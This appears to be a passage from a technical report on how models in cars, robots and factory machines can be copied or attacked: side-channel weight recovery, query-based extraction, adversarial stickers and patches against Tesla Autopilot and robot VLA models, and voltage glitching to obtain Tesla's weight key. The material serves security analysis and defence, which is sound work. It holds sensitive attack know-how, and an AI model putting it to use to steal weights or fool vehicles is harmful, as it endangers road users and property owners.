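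The newest attack on a Jetson works with 8-bit weights. In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) targeted the Tensor Cores of a Jetson Orin Nano, the specialised circuits that do most of the computation in large models. They needed fewer measurements than earlier attacks because they modelled the power use of a group of parallel calculations and combined several results that depend on the same weight. Their test network had only two layers. They also picked up signals from a desktop graphics card running a language model, from 100 centimetres away and through glass, but they describe this part as exploratory.

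*Kraken* raises a problem for companies that adapt a public model. If only a small adapter is private, an attacker can download the rest and needs to recover only the adapter. For the customer-specific robot models that Liu and colleagues describe, this could greatly reduce the number of unknown weights. The attacker would still have to find those weights amid the activity of the full model, which the two-layer experiment did not test.

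Research has also concentrated on chips that are easier to read a model out of than the ones in these machines. Potluri and Koushanfar found in *Model Reverse Engineering Threats for Neural Network Hardware* that about 64 percent of the published work on attacks and defences concerns hardware that performs calculations one at a time. Most products on the market use parallel accelerators.

### Evidence from robots and factories

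There is little public evidence of anyone reading weights out of a robot or factory controller in actual use. Gong and colleagues open their review of 96 papers on robot security with other dangers, such as researchers using prompts to make robots from Clearpath and Unitree behave harmfully. The Jetson experiments are the closest available evidence, because many robots contain a computer from the same family. But those experiments used small networks on developer boards. In a robot, other programs may run on the same graphics processor and add noise.

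There is even less evidence for factories. The industrial park at EclipseCon was imaginary, and VDMA's piracy figures do not show how the copiers obtained what they copied. A thief with an industrial PC would probably try the storage drive before attempting a laboratory attack. It is hard to estimate how often that would work, because nobody seems to have counted the unencrypted models in production machines, as Nayan and colleagues did for phone apps.

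## How a model can be copied from its behaviour

Someone who cannot read the weights can still run the machine and record what it does. In extraction by queries, the copier gives the model many inputs, saves each input with the model's answer, and trains a new model on these pairs. Researchers call the original model the victim and the new one the substitute. If f is the victim, g the substitute and x₁ to xₙ the inputs, training looks for the weights of g that make this average as small as possible:

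(1/n) × [ L(g(x₁), f(x₁)) + … + L(g(xₙ), f(xₙ)) ]

L measures how far apart two answers are. For numbers, it is often the squared difference. If the welding model sets 120 amperes for a sheet and the substitute sets 117, that sheet adds 9 to the sum. The formula does not include the correct current, so the substitute also learns the victim's mistakes.

### What counts as a good copy

Suppose the vial-inspection model judges 95 of 100 strips correctly. A substitute that gives the same answer on all 100 repeats the five mistakes. Its accuracy, the share of correct answers, is 95 percent, and its fidelity, the share of answers that match the victim's, is 100 percent. A substitute that judges every strip correctly has an accuracy of 100 percent and a fidelity of 95 percent. According to *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (2019), accuracy matters to a thief who wants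 a working product, while fidelity matters to an attacker who wants to study the victim before attacking it.

Recovering a model's weights is a different goal from copying its behaviour, and queries alone often cannot achieve it. Swapping two artificial neurons in a layer, together with their connections, changes the order of the stored weights but not the model's answers, so no query can show which order the owner has. *SNIFF* (2020) notes that exact recovery from queries is impossible for many types of network.

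The next best result is a network that gives the same output as the victim for every input. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020) came very close with small networks. The outputs of some copies differed from the original's by less than 0.0000000000001 on all but about one in a billion inputs. Ordinary training on input-output pairs is less exact because it involves chance. Even tiny variations in how a graphics processor does arithmetic lead to a slightly different network each time.

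### Signs, pedestrians and road scenes

In 2021 Lekkala and colleagues tried to extract two models of the kind used in cars. Their software generated artificial inputs, collected the target model's outputs and used them to train a substitute. Because they could see the substitute's internals, they could use it to compute adversarial examples, which they then tested on the target model.

One victim model sorted photographs of traffic signs into 43 types with 97 percent accuracy. The substitute was trained on the victim's responses to random square blobs that looked nothing like signs, but its five best guesses included the right sign 91.69 percent of the time. Adding altered versions of 3 percent of the original dataset's images to the training inputs raised this to 94.47 percent. Five random guesses would include the right sign only about 12 percent of the time.

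The other victim model located pedestrians. Lekkala and colleagues scored it and its substitute on the area shared by the predicted and true outlines, divided by the total area the outlines cover. The victim scored 96.1 percent and the substitute 85.7 percent. The substitute was a fairly rough copy, but noise computed on it still fooled the victim at a strength of 7 percent, compared with 5 percent for noise computed on the victim itself.

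Lekkala and colleagues were also developing AIShield, a Bosch product that defends against extraction, so they had a commercial interest in the threat. They don't report how many queries they used, and they did not attack a complete vehicle.

Random blobs can work for copying a sign classifier because it labels every picture as some sign. An object detector, which draws boxes around objects and labels them, typically returns nothing for a picture unlike its training data. Li, Shi and colleagues (2023) therefore used real photographs in *MEAOD*. They trained victims on nuImages, a driving dataset from the company Motional, and gave the copier unlabelled pictures from BDD100K, a public collection of 100,000 road images. In each round, the copier sent the victim the pictures for which the substitute's predictions were least certain. Web searches supplied more pictures of objects that were rare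 in the collection, as traffic cones can be.

With 10,000 queries, the substitutes reached roughly 70 to 85 percent of the victims' scores on driving images. Pictures chosen at random gave 55 to 70 percent, so much of the result came from having suitable road images. More queries helped, but the best result levelled off at about 86 percent in tests of up to 25,000 queries. Training a substitute took about 28 hours, compared with 80 to 127 hours for the originals.

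The larger saving is probably in labelling, one of TuSimple's big expenses, because the original model labels the copier's pictures for free. A detector with 86 percent of the original's score would be risky to put in a car, but a company could use it as a starting point and correct its labels by hand.

### When the answer is a movement

A robot model's output for a camera image is a series of numbers that say how far each joint should move. This gives the copier more information per query than a single word such as "stop". However, training a substitute to minimise the squared difference between its numbers and the original's can fail when the robot has more than one way to do a task. If the robot sometimes reaches around a box on the left and sometimes on the right, the substitute will learn the average of the two movements and hit the box.

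The copier may also see only part of the model's answer. Liu and colleagues describe models that output 32 numbers per step, of which a single-arm robot uses 7 and a two-arm robot uses 14. The robot's software may then limit, smooth or delay the commands. If the model's command jumps from 0 to 10 and the software closes half the remaining gap at each step, the arm receives 5, then 7.5, then 8.75. Someone who records the arm learns the smoothed movement, and the controller in their own robot will smooth it again. Waymo's cars use separate software to check the planned path, so a recording of a car braking would not show whether the model or the check was responsible.

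Small errors also add up, since each movement changes what the robot sees next. *Beyond Policy Patches* (2026) shows this effect in robots learning from specialist models. A robot completed its task every time when a specialist model took over the critical part from the general model. After training on ten recordings of the specialist, the general model succeeded in 18 of 30 trials (60 percent). It had copied the specialist's jitter as well as its useful corrections. The recordings may also have held few examples of how to return to the recorded path after straying from it.

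A copier can reduce this problem by letting the substitute model, or "student", practise the task. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *TAD*, recorded 1,280 attempts by a "teacher" model to put an object on a plate in simulation, and used only the joint positions. A second network learned to tell the teacher's joint positions from the student's. The student then practised, earning a higher reward the more its positions resembled the teacher's. Its success rate rose from 26.2 to 76.6 percent, compared with the teacher's 93.8 percent. A student trained with the teacher's internal scores reached 81.6 percent with a fifth as many practice attempts.

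In this experiment, keeping the model's internals secret lowered the copy's score by five percentage points and meant it needed much more practice. But the test covered only one simulated task, and the student had the same architecture as the teacher and some earlier training. The student also sometimes reached the goal and then undid it. In one attempt, it put the object on the plate, then picked it up again and took it away.

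On a real robot arm, *VLA-MOPD* (2026) raised a student's success rate on three tasks from 70.0 to 90.0 percent, close to its teachers' 93.3 percent, after the student practised each task 100 times. The distillation used full access to the teachers, so the result is better evidence of what a model's owner could do than of what a thief could do.

*Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving via Distilled Planner Surrogates* (2026) built imitations of driving planners, the models that choose a car's path, to find dangerous situations for testing. Each imitation combined a new part that prepares the input with the planner's own final part, weights included, so someone with only black-box access could not have built it.

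There is little public research on stealing such models through queries. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey of models that learn by trial and error, describes extraction attacks on them as limited. Gong and colleagues list representative attacks on the general-purpose models in robots, and none of those attacks copies a model.

### How long the queries take

At one query a second, a million queries take about 11.6 days on one machine running day and night, or about 28 hours on ten machines. Someone copying the model can also take the computer out of the machine and feed it recorded images on a bench, where the time per call limits the query rate. The last two columns of the table use the fastest and slowest calls that Xu and colleagues timed on a Jetson.

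| Number of queries | One unit, one query a second | Ten units, one query a second each | One bench computer, 77 ms per call | One bench computer, 6.3 s per call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.8 hours | 17 minutes | 13 minutes | 17.5 hours |
| 100,000 | 28 hours | 2.8 hours | 2.1 hours | 7.3 days |
| 1,000,000 | 11.6 days | 28 hours | 21 hours | 73 days |

Li and colleagues needed 10,000 queries, and *DiMEx* (2026) puts the typical budget for attacks on image classifiers at fewer than 100,000. Someone who holds the device has enough time to make that many queries.

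The harder part is finding useful inputs. A bench computer needs images from all its cameras and matching readings from its other sensors. Recorded drives can supply these, but a recording does not react to the model's output. If the model outputs a command to brake, the next image still shows the car moving at its old speed, so the copier learns the model's response to one moment and not how it handles the whole situation. A simulator does react, but rendering realistic images is slow. In the planner study, a 5.4-second clip from six cameras took about 1.4 hours to render on a graphics processor. At that rate, a million moments would take more than 21,000 processor-hours.

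With a real robot, somebody has to put the objects back after each attempt. If the attempt and the reset together take 30 seconds, 1,280 attempts take about 11 hours, which is manageable. Zhu and Wang's student model made 76,800 practice attempts, but in a simulator and without the teacher.

Recording more robots saves time but doesn't necessarily add variety, since ten robots in the same warehouse produce ten times as many recordings of the same shelves. *Remotely Detectable Robot Policy Watermarking* (2025) argues that copying a driving model or a general robot model from one robot or a handful may not be worth the cost, because the original learned from huge amounts of varied private data. This argument is weaker when the copier only wants a robot for that warehouse, and it hardly applies to a factory model that does one job.

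### Extraction or ordinary learning

*Adversarial Exploitation of Policy Imitation* (2019) observes that copying a model from its behaviour closely resembles learning from demonstrations. The training can be identical, so the difference lies in whose answers the copier trains on and whether the owner agreed.

A company could try to copy a rival's self-driving model by filming the rival's cars from the outside. Any car with cameras records the vehicles around it, and its maker may use the recordings to predict how traffic moves. This is ordinary learning, even if some of those vehicles belong to a rival. It becomes attempted extraction if the company collects recordings of the rival's cars in particular and trains its own planner to drive as they do. *Preventing Imitation Learning with Adversarial Policy Ensembles* (Zhan, Tiomkin and Abbeel, 2020) treats this as a real threat to robots at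 work in public. But the company can't choose the situations, doesn't have the rival's sensor readings, and sees only the movement that passed the rival's safety checks. It would probably learn more about good driving in general than about the rival's model.

The buyer of a robot can record its camera images and movements while it runs on the model it came with. Training a substitute model on those recordings is extraction, unless the seller allowed it. If a worker guides the arm by hand instead, the recordings still come from the robot, but the movements are the worker's, so the buyer is collecting its own demonstrations.

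Two firms that train on the same public data may end up with similar models without either copying the other. Two good models will also agree on many inputs because both are right. Separately trained models can still behave differently, though. *Stealing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Fun and Profit* (2020) found that, in the simple task of balancing a pole on a cart, a substitute could behave very much like the model it copied. It also used a separately trained model as a comparison, which is a sensible precaution for anyone who wants to use similarity as proof of copying.

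An extraction can also use public data. The copier in Li and colleagues' experiment used public road images, which a competitor could lawfully train on with their public labels. It was extraction because the copier discarded those labels and used the victim model's outputs instead.

### Defences at the output

An online service can make its answers less informative by returning only the name of a sign, without a probability for each of the 43 types, or by slightly distorting the probabilities. *FlowGuard* (2026), which deals with intrusion detectors for energy systems, points out that distorted probabilities don't prevent extraction when the copier needs only the labels. *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction* (2025) assumes a copier who needs only the labels and has no realistic data.

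A car cannot make its steering commands much coarser. If the software rounded every command to the nearest five degrees, a car that needed two degrees to follow a bend would go straight on. For object detectors, Li and colleagues suggest another defence, randomly giving some confident detections a low score. A copier normally discards low-scoring detections, so it would lose these objects. Li and colleagues admit that this could also affect normal users. In a car, the planner might ignore the same objects, which could include a pedestrian.

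Query limits are also hard to use. Li and colleagues needed 10,000 queries to copy a detector, and a car that runs its model ten times a second makes that many in about 17 minutes of ordinary driving. Any limit low enough to prevent copying would therefore also block the model's normal use.

A service can instead look for unusual queries. The best-known method, PRADA, measures how much a customer's queries differ from one another and raises an alarm if the differences don't follow the expected bell-shaped curve. It can catch artificial inputs but, according to *DiMEx*, fails against natural-looking ones, which would include ordinary road photographs. Someone copying an online model can also spread the queries over many accounts, a threat that *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) addresses. Similarly, someone copying a model built into a machine can buy several units and keep them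 offline, so that the model's owner never sees the queries.

Even if a detector caught every unusual input, the car's software couldn't safely refuse to respond while the car is moving. Attempts to copy the model can produce unusual inputs, but so can a mattress on the motorway, and that is when the car most needs an answer. The software can record the input and report it when the car is next online.

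For robots, Zhan and colleagues propose training a group of models that each do the task almost perfectly but whose combined recordings mislead anyone who imitates them. In the box's example, one model goes left and another goes right. A factory would have to test every model in the group, and people working beside the robot would find its movements harder to predict. *Benchmarking Without Teaching* (2026) describes a way to alter the recordings a company publishes so that they are poor training material. A robot model trained on the altered recordings succeeded in 26.0 percent of trials, compared with 73.0 percent for one trained on clean recordings. This method does not protect a robot that has been sold, because the buyer can make clean recordings of it.

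Inspection machines can make more use of such defences. The vial machine could report only "accept" or "reject", without showing its redrawn pictures, since the mechanism that removes bad strips needs nothing else. A copier would then learn much less from each strip, but the plant's technicians would lose the pictures that show them why the machine rejected a strip.

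## Whether a secret model makes a vehicle or robot safer

Companies keep their models secret for commercial reasons, but there is also a safety argument for secrecy. An attacker with white-box access to a model can more easily find adversarial examples, which also work in the physical world, for instance as stickers on a stop sign. Keeping the weights secret therefore helps protect the people in and around the company's machines.

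Lekkala and colleagues fooled a pedestrian detector using only the internals of their own substitute model, which casts some doubt on the idea that a secret model makes a vehicle or robot safer.

### How the weights help an attacker

An attacker who has the weights can calculate how slightly brightening or darkening any pixel would change the output. A much simplified model might multiply the brightness of each of 10,000 pixels by a weight and add up the results. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1 and the weights have an average size of 0.01, ignoring plus and minus signs. If the attacker changes every pixel by 0.01, too little for anyone to notice, in whichever direction raises the total, the total rises by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out.

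A real network is more complicated than a sum, but with the weights, software can calculate the effect of every pixel in about the time it takes to run the model a few times. Without them, the attacker has to change the input and watch the output. A camera image of 1,280 by 960 pixels has about 1.2 million pixels, so testing each one at one query a second would take about two weeks. The attacker would then have to repeat the tests on the slightly altered image.

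*Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a faster way to search for patches, printed patterns meant to confuse a driving model, without using the model's internals. The method tries random changes to the whole patch and moves in the directions that work. This takes about 6,000 queries per patch, or 100 minutes at one query a second. Access to the internals makes the work easier, but someone who has the device can manage without it.

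### The Tesla Autopilot study

*Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) describes a well-known test on a car sold to the public, carried out by Keen Security Lab, part of the Chinese internet company Tencent. The lab's researchers had already found a way to take full control of a Tesla Model S's driving computer remotely. They reported the flaw to Tesla, which fixed it, and then used their access to a 2018 version of the software to study how the car's vision system works.

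Tesla had not encrypted the software, so the researchers could read much of it. The networks were harder to understand because Tesla had converted their calculations from 32-bit to 8-bit numbers and compiled some of the layers in a private format. The researchers therefore treated the networks as black boxes. They replaced the camera image with one of their own just before it reached a network, then read the network's output.

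The researchers first tried to make the automatic wipers start on a dry windscreen. Tesla used a camera instead of a rain sensor, and a network gave each image a score between 0 and 1 for how likely the windscreen was to be wet. The known black-box methods they tried needed too many tests, since each test on the car took at least a second. They switched to a search that starts with 50 random noise patterns and repeatedly moves each one towards the best patterns found so far. It raised the rain score of one image from 0.0113 to 0.8204, although people could hardly see the difference. When the researchers fed this image to the car, the wipers ran fast.

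Nobody outside the car can alter every pixel of its camera image, so the researchers put a screen in front of the car and used the car's own rain score to search for a picture to display. They found one that had the same effect as water on the windscreen. Tesla replied that drivers would not face this situation and that it was not a safety issue.

Lane recognition mattered more, because it affects steering. The researchers first tried to hide a real lane line from the system. Heavy changes to the digital image worked, but milder ones had almost no effect. On a real road, patches around a line removed it from the car's display, but they were so conspicuous that a driver would probably notice them. The lab concluded the lane recognition was robust, and suspected that Tesla had trained it on many broken or partly covered lines.

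A network that accepts very poor lane lines might also accept false ones. When the researchers added three tiny squares to a camera image, the network detected a lane with high confidence. They then put small stickers on the ground at an intersection. With Autosteer on, the car treated the stickers as a continuation of its lane and headed into the oncoming lane.

Access to the computer helped the researchers develop this attack, but carrying it out required neither that access nor the model's weights. According to the lab, an attacker can fool a car's wipers or lane recognition without breaking into the car. Jing, Tang and colleagues later extended the lane attack on the same software version in *Too Good to Be Safe*. They analysed Tesla's software to find where the camera image goes in and where the detected lanes come out, so that a computer could search for effective markings. Searching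 by moving stickers around by hand is slow and error-prone.

*Too Good to Be Safe* (Ju, 2024), a seminar talk about that paper, suggests making model extraction harder as one defence. That would not have stopped these researchers, who did not need to extract the model. Someone at the seminar asked a more relevant question: would the attack still be realistic if the carmaker had encrypted and disguised its software well? Good encryption would probably have kept the researchers from inserting images and reading scores, at least until they got around it. They could still have tested stickers by driving over them and watching the lane display, but this would have taken much longer.

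In a reply that Tencent Keen Security Lab published, Tesla called the lane attack "not a real-world concern" because a driver can override Autopilot at any time with the steering wheel or brakes, and should always be ready to do so. The reply did not mention secrecy.

In *Dirty Road Can Attack*, Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020) give a reason to doubt this. They tested attacks on OpenPilot, a lane-keeping system whose code is public, in 80 scenarios from recorded drives. Digitally added road patches, made to look like dirty repairs, pushed the simulated car out of its lane in at least 97.5 percent of the scenarios. This took 0.903 seconds or less on average, while a driver needs about 2.5 seconds to react. The Tencent lab's kind of attack was much less effective on roads with lane lines, which were absent where the lab had placed its stickers. On such roads, adding straight white lines over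 a 12-metre stretch worked in only 2.5 percent of the scenarios.

The Tencent lab also steered the car with a wireless gamepad. This attack did require breaking into the car's computer, and it worked even at high speed when cruise control was on. Tesla said that updates in 2017 and 2018 had fixed the main vulnerability before the lab reported this research. Keeping intruders out of the computer makes a car safer, but hiding the weights is a separate measure and would not stop an intruder from steering the car.

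### From a fooled model to a fooled car

The safety argument also assumes that adversarial examples work in the physical world. The Tencent stickers did, but a car is often harder to fool than the model inside it. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) reproduced three published sticker attacks and tested whether they could hide stop signs and 25 mph signs from four recent cars of popular brands. The attacks succeeded 60.5 to 98.7 percent of the time against the research models used to design them and, in the original papers, an average of 51.6 percent of the time against other research models. On the commercial cars, only 2 of 30 combinations of attack, sign, research model used to design the attack, and car worked (6.67 percent).

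Both successes hid the stop sign from the same car, and both worked in all three attempts. One came from an attack that had carried over to other research models only 18.9 percent of the time. The attack with the highest success rate on research models, 89.8 percent, failed on every car. The tests were small and done at 5 mph in good light, but they suggest that success on research models is a poor guide to results on the road.

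The carmakers' secrecy may explain part of the gap, since the attackers had to practise on other models. But Wang and colleagues think the cars' memory is another major factor. Three of the four cars remembered a sign after seeing it for one second, even when the researchers then hid it for a minute, and forgot it only after driving past the spot. An attacker who wants to hide a sign must therefore succeed at every moment when the car might detect it. If a sticker works 90 percent of the time and there are 20 such moments, all independent, the chance that it works at every one is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent.

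When Wang and colleagues took this memory into account, the success rates of some attacks, reported as roughly 50 to 90 percent, fell to 6.6 percent or less, even with white-box access. In these cases, the memory protected the cars whether or not the weights were secret. However, it makes the opposite attack, using a fake sign, easier. A fake sign that works 10 percent of the time at each moment has an 88 percent chance of working at least once in 20 moments.

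Other parts of a car can also stop an attack from working. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites attacks that made a detector miss objects more than 70 percent of the time but could still fail once tracking, planning and control software were involved. But these other parts don't always help. Sato and colleagues installed OpenPilot on a Toyota Camry and fed it the false lane readings that their patch had caused in simulation. The car hit cardboard boxes beside its lane in all ten trials, and its automatic emergency braking never came on. Without the false readings, it avoided the boxes every time.

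### Attacks made on a different model

Secrecy protects people only if attackers also cannot practise on a similar model. In a transferred attack, they develop an adversarial example on a model they can inspect, then use it on one they cannot. This can work because separately trained models often learn similar image features. Sato and colleagues found that road patches made for one of three versions of OpenPilot's lane model also worked on the others 63 percent of the time on average. They could not test the patches on Tesla's or General Motors' systems, because an equivalent test needed open code.

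For robots, the most detailed comparisons involve VLA models, many of which come from public base models. In three papers, the attacker adds a patch to the robot's camera view so that it fails at its task: *When Robots Obey the Patch* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2025), *VLA-Hijack* (Fu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) and *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation* (Pang, Feng and colleagues, 2026). The table shows how often simulated robots completed their tasks with and without a patch. The figures for UniVLA, CronusVLA and the separately retrained versions of OpenVLA are averages over four versions of each.

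| Model used to make the patch | Model attacked | Success without a patch | Success with the patch | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | The same model | 84.0% | 0% | Fu and colleagues |
| OpenVLA | A retrained version of OpenVLA | 98.25% | 5.75% | Lu and colleagues |
| OpenVLA | UniVLA | 94.95% | 26.45% | Fu and colleagues |
| OpenVLA | CronusVLA | 91.75% | 78.95% | Fu and colleagues |
| OpenVLA | Versions of OpenVLA retrained separately for different tasks | 97.0% | 43.5% | Lu and colleagues |
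| OpenVLA's public base model | OpenVLA | 68.75% | 33.2% | Pang and colleagues |
| π0.5's public base model | π0.5 | 96.6% | 93.6% | Pang and colleagues |

A patch made using a closely related model could do nearly as much damage as one made using the target. The patch had much less effect on CronusVLA, which works from several camera frames at a time and produces movements in a different way. In the tests by Pang and colleagues, the attacker had no robot model, only the public model for images and text from which OpenVLA was built. Part of the damage came from covering some of the view, since a patch of random noise alone cut OpenVLA's success rate to 48.98 percent. The attack itself therefore accounted for about 16 percentage points of the drop.

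These results are a problem for a company that adapts a public base model with its own demonstrations. Even if it keeps its new weights secret, attackers can download the base model and practise on that. Pang and colleagues observe that the risk shrinks considerably if the company also hides which base model it used. When they made patches for OpenVLA on the wrong base model, PaliGemma, the robot succeeded 48.73 percent of the time, about the same as with random noise. Hiding the base model's name may do more for safety than hiding the weights, but the name is harder to keep secret because anyone who learns it can easily tell others.

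Pang and colleagues attribute π0.5's strong resistance to training that changed much of the base model and to the way π0.5 produces movements. The model starts with a noisy draft and refines it in several steps, which smooths out disturbances. Secrecy does not explain this resistance, but the researchers did not try a patch made on π0.5 itself, so someone with its weights might still be able to fool it. Keeping the weights secret could therefore help protect a model that resists transferred attacks.

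### Time for the maker, obstacles for testers

The results from commercial cars are the best evidence for secrecy. An attacker who wanted to hide a stop sign from passing traffic would not know which models the cars run, and 28 of the 30 combinations that Wang and colleagues tried had no effect. Testing each attempt on a real car also takes time and money, and each query took the Tencent researchers a second. Some attackers will give up. The maker can use the delay to retrain its model or add checks, but otherwise the delay is of little use.

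Secrecy also slows down people who want to find faults before an attacker does. Sato and colleagues could test only OpenPilot, so they did not establish whether more popular systems had the same weakness. White-box access would let independent testers, like attackers, search directly for the most harmful inputs. A maker can do this itself, but outsiders may try things that its engineers did not consider. The Tencent lab found that a few marks on the ground could lead a car towards oncoming traffic, a fault that stray paint might also trigger without an attacker. Wang and colleagues reported their two successful attacks to the carmaker concerned.

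Outsiders can find such faults without the weights if they can get hold of a car and the law allows them to examine it. But a black-box test that finds no faults is weak evidence of safety, because the testers may not have tried an input that triggers one.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Engineers now apply this rule, known as Kerckhoffs's principle, to security in general. An army can change a key overnight, but it cannot count on hiding the design of a cipher that thousands of soldiers use, because the enemy will eventually capture a copy.

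Carmakers sell to anyone who can pay, so they have even less reason to rely on keeping a design secret. Sato and colleagues therefore assume that an attacker can buy or rent the same car and reverse-engineer it.

The weights would make a bad key in this comparison, even though a company can keep them secret while publishing the model's architecture. They fill gigabytes, take a lot of work to retrain and are the same in every car on a given version, whereas a good key is short, easy to replace and different on every device. Using a good key also gives nothing away, but each answer from a model reveals something about it, so queries can be enough to copy it. Even replacing the weights may not stop an attack, since an adversarial patch can still work on a retrained version.

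When the aim is to prevent theft, the weights are more like the message that a cipher protects. A company can encrypt them with a publicly known method and keep only the key secret, as Kerckhoffs recommended. It can still test its cars or robots on the assumption that attackers have the weights.

*Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (Wang, Xu and Li, 2026) describes a defence for robots that can be tested in this way. Patches that carry over between tasks tend to disturb the model's view of the robot's own arm. The defence uses joint sensors to calculate where the arm should appear in the camera image, and compares this with where the model's visual features place it. If the two positions are too far apart, the software treats the image as suspect and masks the parts responsible. Wang, Xu and Li also tried two attacks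 designed to evade this check, and both reduced the robot's performance less than the original attacks did. A car could make a similar comparison. The Tencent researchers pointed out that their car could have ignored the stickers if it had recognised that the false lane led into oncoming traffic.

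## Encrypting weights and running them in protected hardware

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Weights may need encryption in storage on the machine's drive, in transit to the machine or between its parts, and in use while a processor calculates with them. A product may protect them well in one of these states and not at all in another.

Suppose the builder of the vial-inspection machine encrypts the machine's whole drive. A thief who connects the drive to another computer finds only scrambled data, but a thief with access to the running machine can still look for the decrypted weights in its working memory. The key must also be stored somewhere in the machine, because nobody is at the production line to type in a password. If the key is in an ordinary file next to the model, anyone who looks for it can get past the encryption.

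### What common software leaves to the integrator

The company that installs a model often has to add the encryption itself. OpenVINO, Intel's free software for running trained models, does not encrypt, decrypt or authenticate them, according to its security guide, which suggests adding these functions with other tools such as OpenSSL. OpenVINO can load only a decrypted model, so the guide's sample program decrypts the model into a temporary block of memory. A user also has to give the sample program the password, which would not work for a machine that starts unattended.

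The guide recommends using Intel SGX, a TEE in some Intel processors, to protect the decryption secrets and tie them to one device. That protects the key, but the decrypted model still goes into ordinary memory. Intel has also dropped SGX from its newer Core processors, which many industrial PCs use, but kept it in its Xeon server chips.

OpenVINO has since closed part of this gap. According to *newest release of openvino 20254 is here* (2025), a repost of Intel's announcement, version 2025.4 added an encrypted format for storing and transmitting models. The format belongs to OpenVINO GenAI, the part for generative models such as chatbots. A defect detector would normally run on the main OpenVINO software, where the integrator still has to handle encryption.

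The newest version, 2026.4, lets a program control a robot from another computer on the local network. According to the release notes (OpenVINO, 2026), this remote mode sets up no authentication or encryption, so any program that can reach the robot's command channel can move it. Remote mode is off by default, and OpenVINO advises using it only on an isolated network or with added access controls and encryption. The main danger is to people near the robot, but an intruder could also read the robot's state and collect recordings to train an imitation of its model.

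Some suppliers also help with key management. Huawei Ascend's *Overall Solution*, part of the documentation for Huawei's AI chips, describes a central key service that a software company builds into its own platform. The service creates and controls the master keys and distributes the working keys that encrypt and decrypt models on the devices, so the company doesn't have to design its own key management.

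### How Tesla protects its weights

Tesla protects its weights in all three states, and outsiders know how because researchers took the system apart. *Glitching AP4*, by Kühnapfel, Werling and colleagues, most of them from the Technical University of Berlin, examines the Autopilot computer that Tesla introduced in 2023, known as HW4 or AI4. The slides are undated but appear on the website of RuhrSec, a security conference in Bochum. The talk was probably at the 2025 conference, held on 20 and 21 February according to the Horst Görtz Institute's *RuhrSec 2025 offers knowledge transfer and networking*.

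Tesla's computers from 2016 and 2017 had unencrypted storage. They used the Nvidia chip whose secure boot Bittner and colleagues defeated. Chaos Computer Club's *Making the Magic Leap past NVIDIA's secure bootchain* describes another hacker's attack on the same chip. In 2019 Tesla switched to chips of its own design and began encrypting the storage. When Tesla sets up an HW4 computer, the chip generates a random number, derives a storage key from it, writes the key into write-once memory and then deletes the random number. The storage is unreadable if moved to another computer.

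Storage encryption hides nothing from software running in the car, because the chip decrypts each file as the software reads it. Tesla therefore encrypts the weights separately, with what the researchers call the weight encryption key:

1. The car downloads the encrypted weights from Tesla's servers and asks for the weight key.
2. The server encrypts the weight key for that car, signs the message and sends it.
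3. A safety processor inside the car's chip checks the signature and decrypts the weight key.
4. The chip encrypts the weight key again, this time with a key of its own, and saves the result in the car.
5. To run the model, the car loads the encrypted weights into the secure memory of the neural processor, the part of the chip that runs networks. The chip recovers the weight key and decrypts the weights there. In readable form, they never leave that memory.

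In step 2, the server can encrypt a message for the car although the two have never shared a secret. A version with small numbers shows how. Everybody knows the numbers 2 and 13. The car chooses a secret number, 5, calculates 2⁵ = 32, divides by 13 and publishes the remainder, 6. The server chooses 4 as its secret for this one message, calculates 2⁴ = 16, divides by 13 and sends the remainder, 3. The car then calculates 3⁵ = 243, and the server calculates 6⁴ = 1,296. When they divide these results by 13, both get a remainder of 9, which they can use to make a key. An eavesdropper has seen only the 6 and the 3, but with such small numbers could try every possible secret. Tesla therefore uses a related calculation on elliptic curves, with numbers hundreds of bits long.

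Step 4 lets the car load its model later without a connection. Copying the saved key to another car would not help a thief, because that car's chip has a different key.

### How the researchers got the weight key

The researchers attacked secure boot. When the computer starts, its security processor compares a certificate, which identifies whose software to trust, with a value fixed in the chip. The researchers replaced the certificate with their own and briefly lowered the processor's supply voltage during the comparison. This usually had no effect or made the chip restart, but occasionally the processor accepted the false certificate and then any software the researchers had signed.

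On the one chip measured, 292 of 60,083 attempts succeeded, or about one in 206. The equipment made 33 attempts a second, so it succeeded about once every six seconds, and the whole test took half an hour. The check rejected the false certificate more than 99.5 percent of the time, but this gave little protection against someone who could keep trying. Even if the chip had enforced a one-minute wait after each failure, a success would have taken about three and a half hours on average.

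Preparing the attack took much longer. The group had first broken the previous generation, HW3, and presented the result in Chaos Computer Club's *Back in the Driver's Seat* (2023). Notebookcheck's *Tesla’s Autopilot hacked by German students* puts the cost of the tools at 600 euros. According to Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2024), the researchers needed several months to adjust their circuit. Keysight, which sells hardware testing equipment, adds that any professional hardware lab should be able to do the same with modern equipment. For HW4, Kühnapfel and colleagues had to remove more components from the board, but the attack was mostly the same, and they found no new defences.

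On HW3, the researchers copied some of Tesla's software and videos of people's driving, but Keysight notes that encryption protected other data. On HW4, they list things an attacker can extract, including the weight key, the key that identifies the car to Tesla's servers and, with a question mark, the storage key.

The researchers could get the weight key because the safety processor decrypted it and then held it in memory that their software could read. The neural processor's secure memory then no longer protected the weights, since anyone with the encrypted weights and the key can decrypt them on their own computer. The researchers call this a threat to Tesla's intellectual property, especially the weights, but their slides do not report decrypting a driving model.

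The chip's root key, from which it derives other keys, seemed safe, as did the chip's own encryption keys. A circuit called the crypto engine can load such keys directly into key slots, where software can use but not read them. Kühnapfel and colleagues recommend key slots wherever possible. If Tesla had kept the weight key in one, the researchers' software might have been able to make the chip decrypt weights, but the decrypted weights would have stayed in the secure memory.

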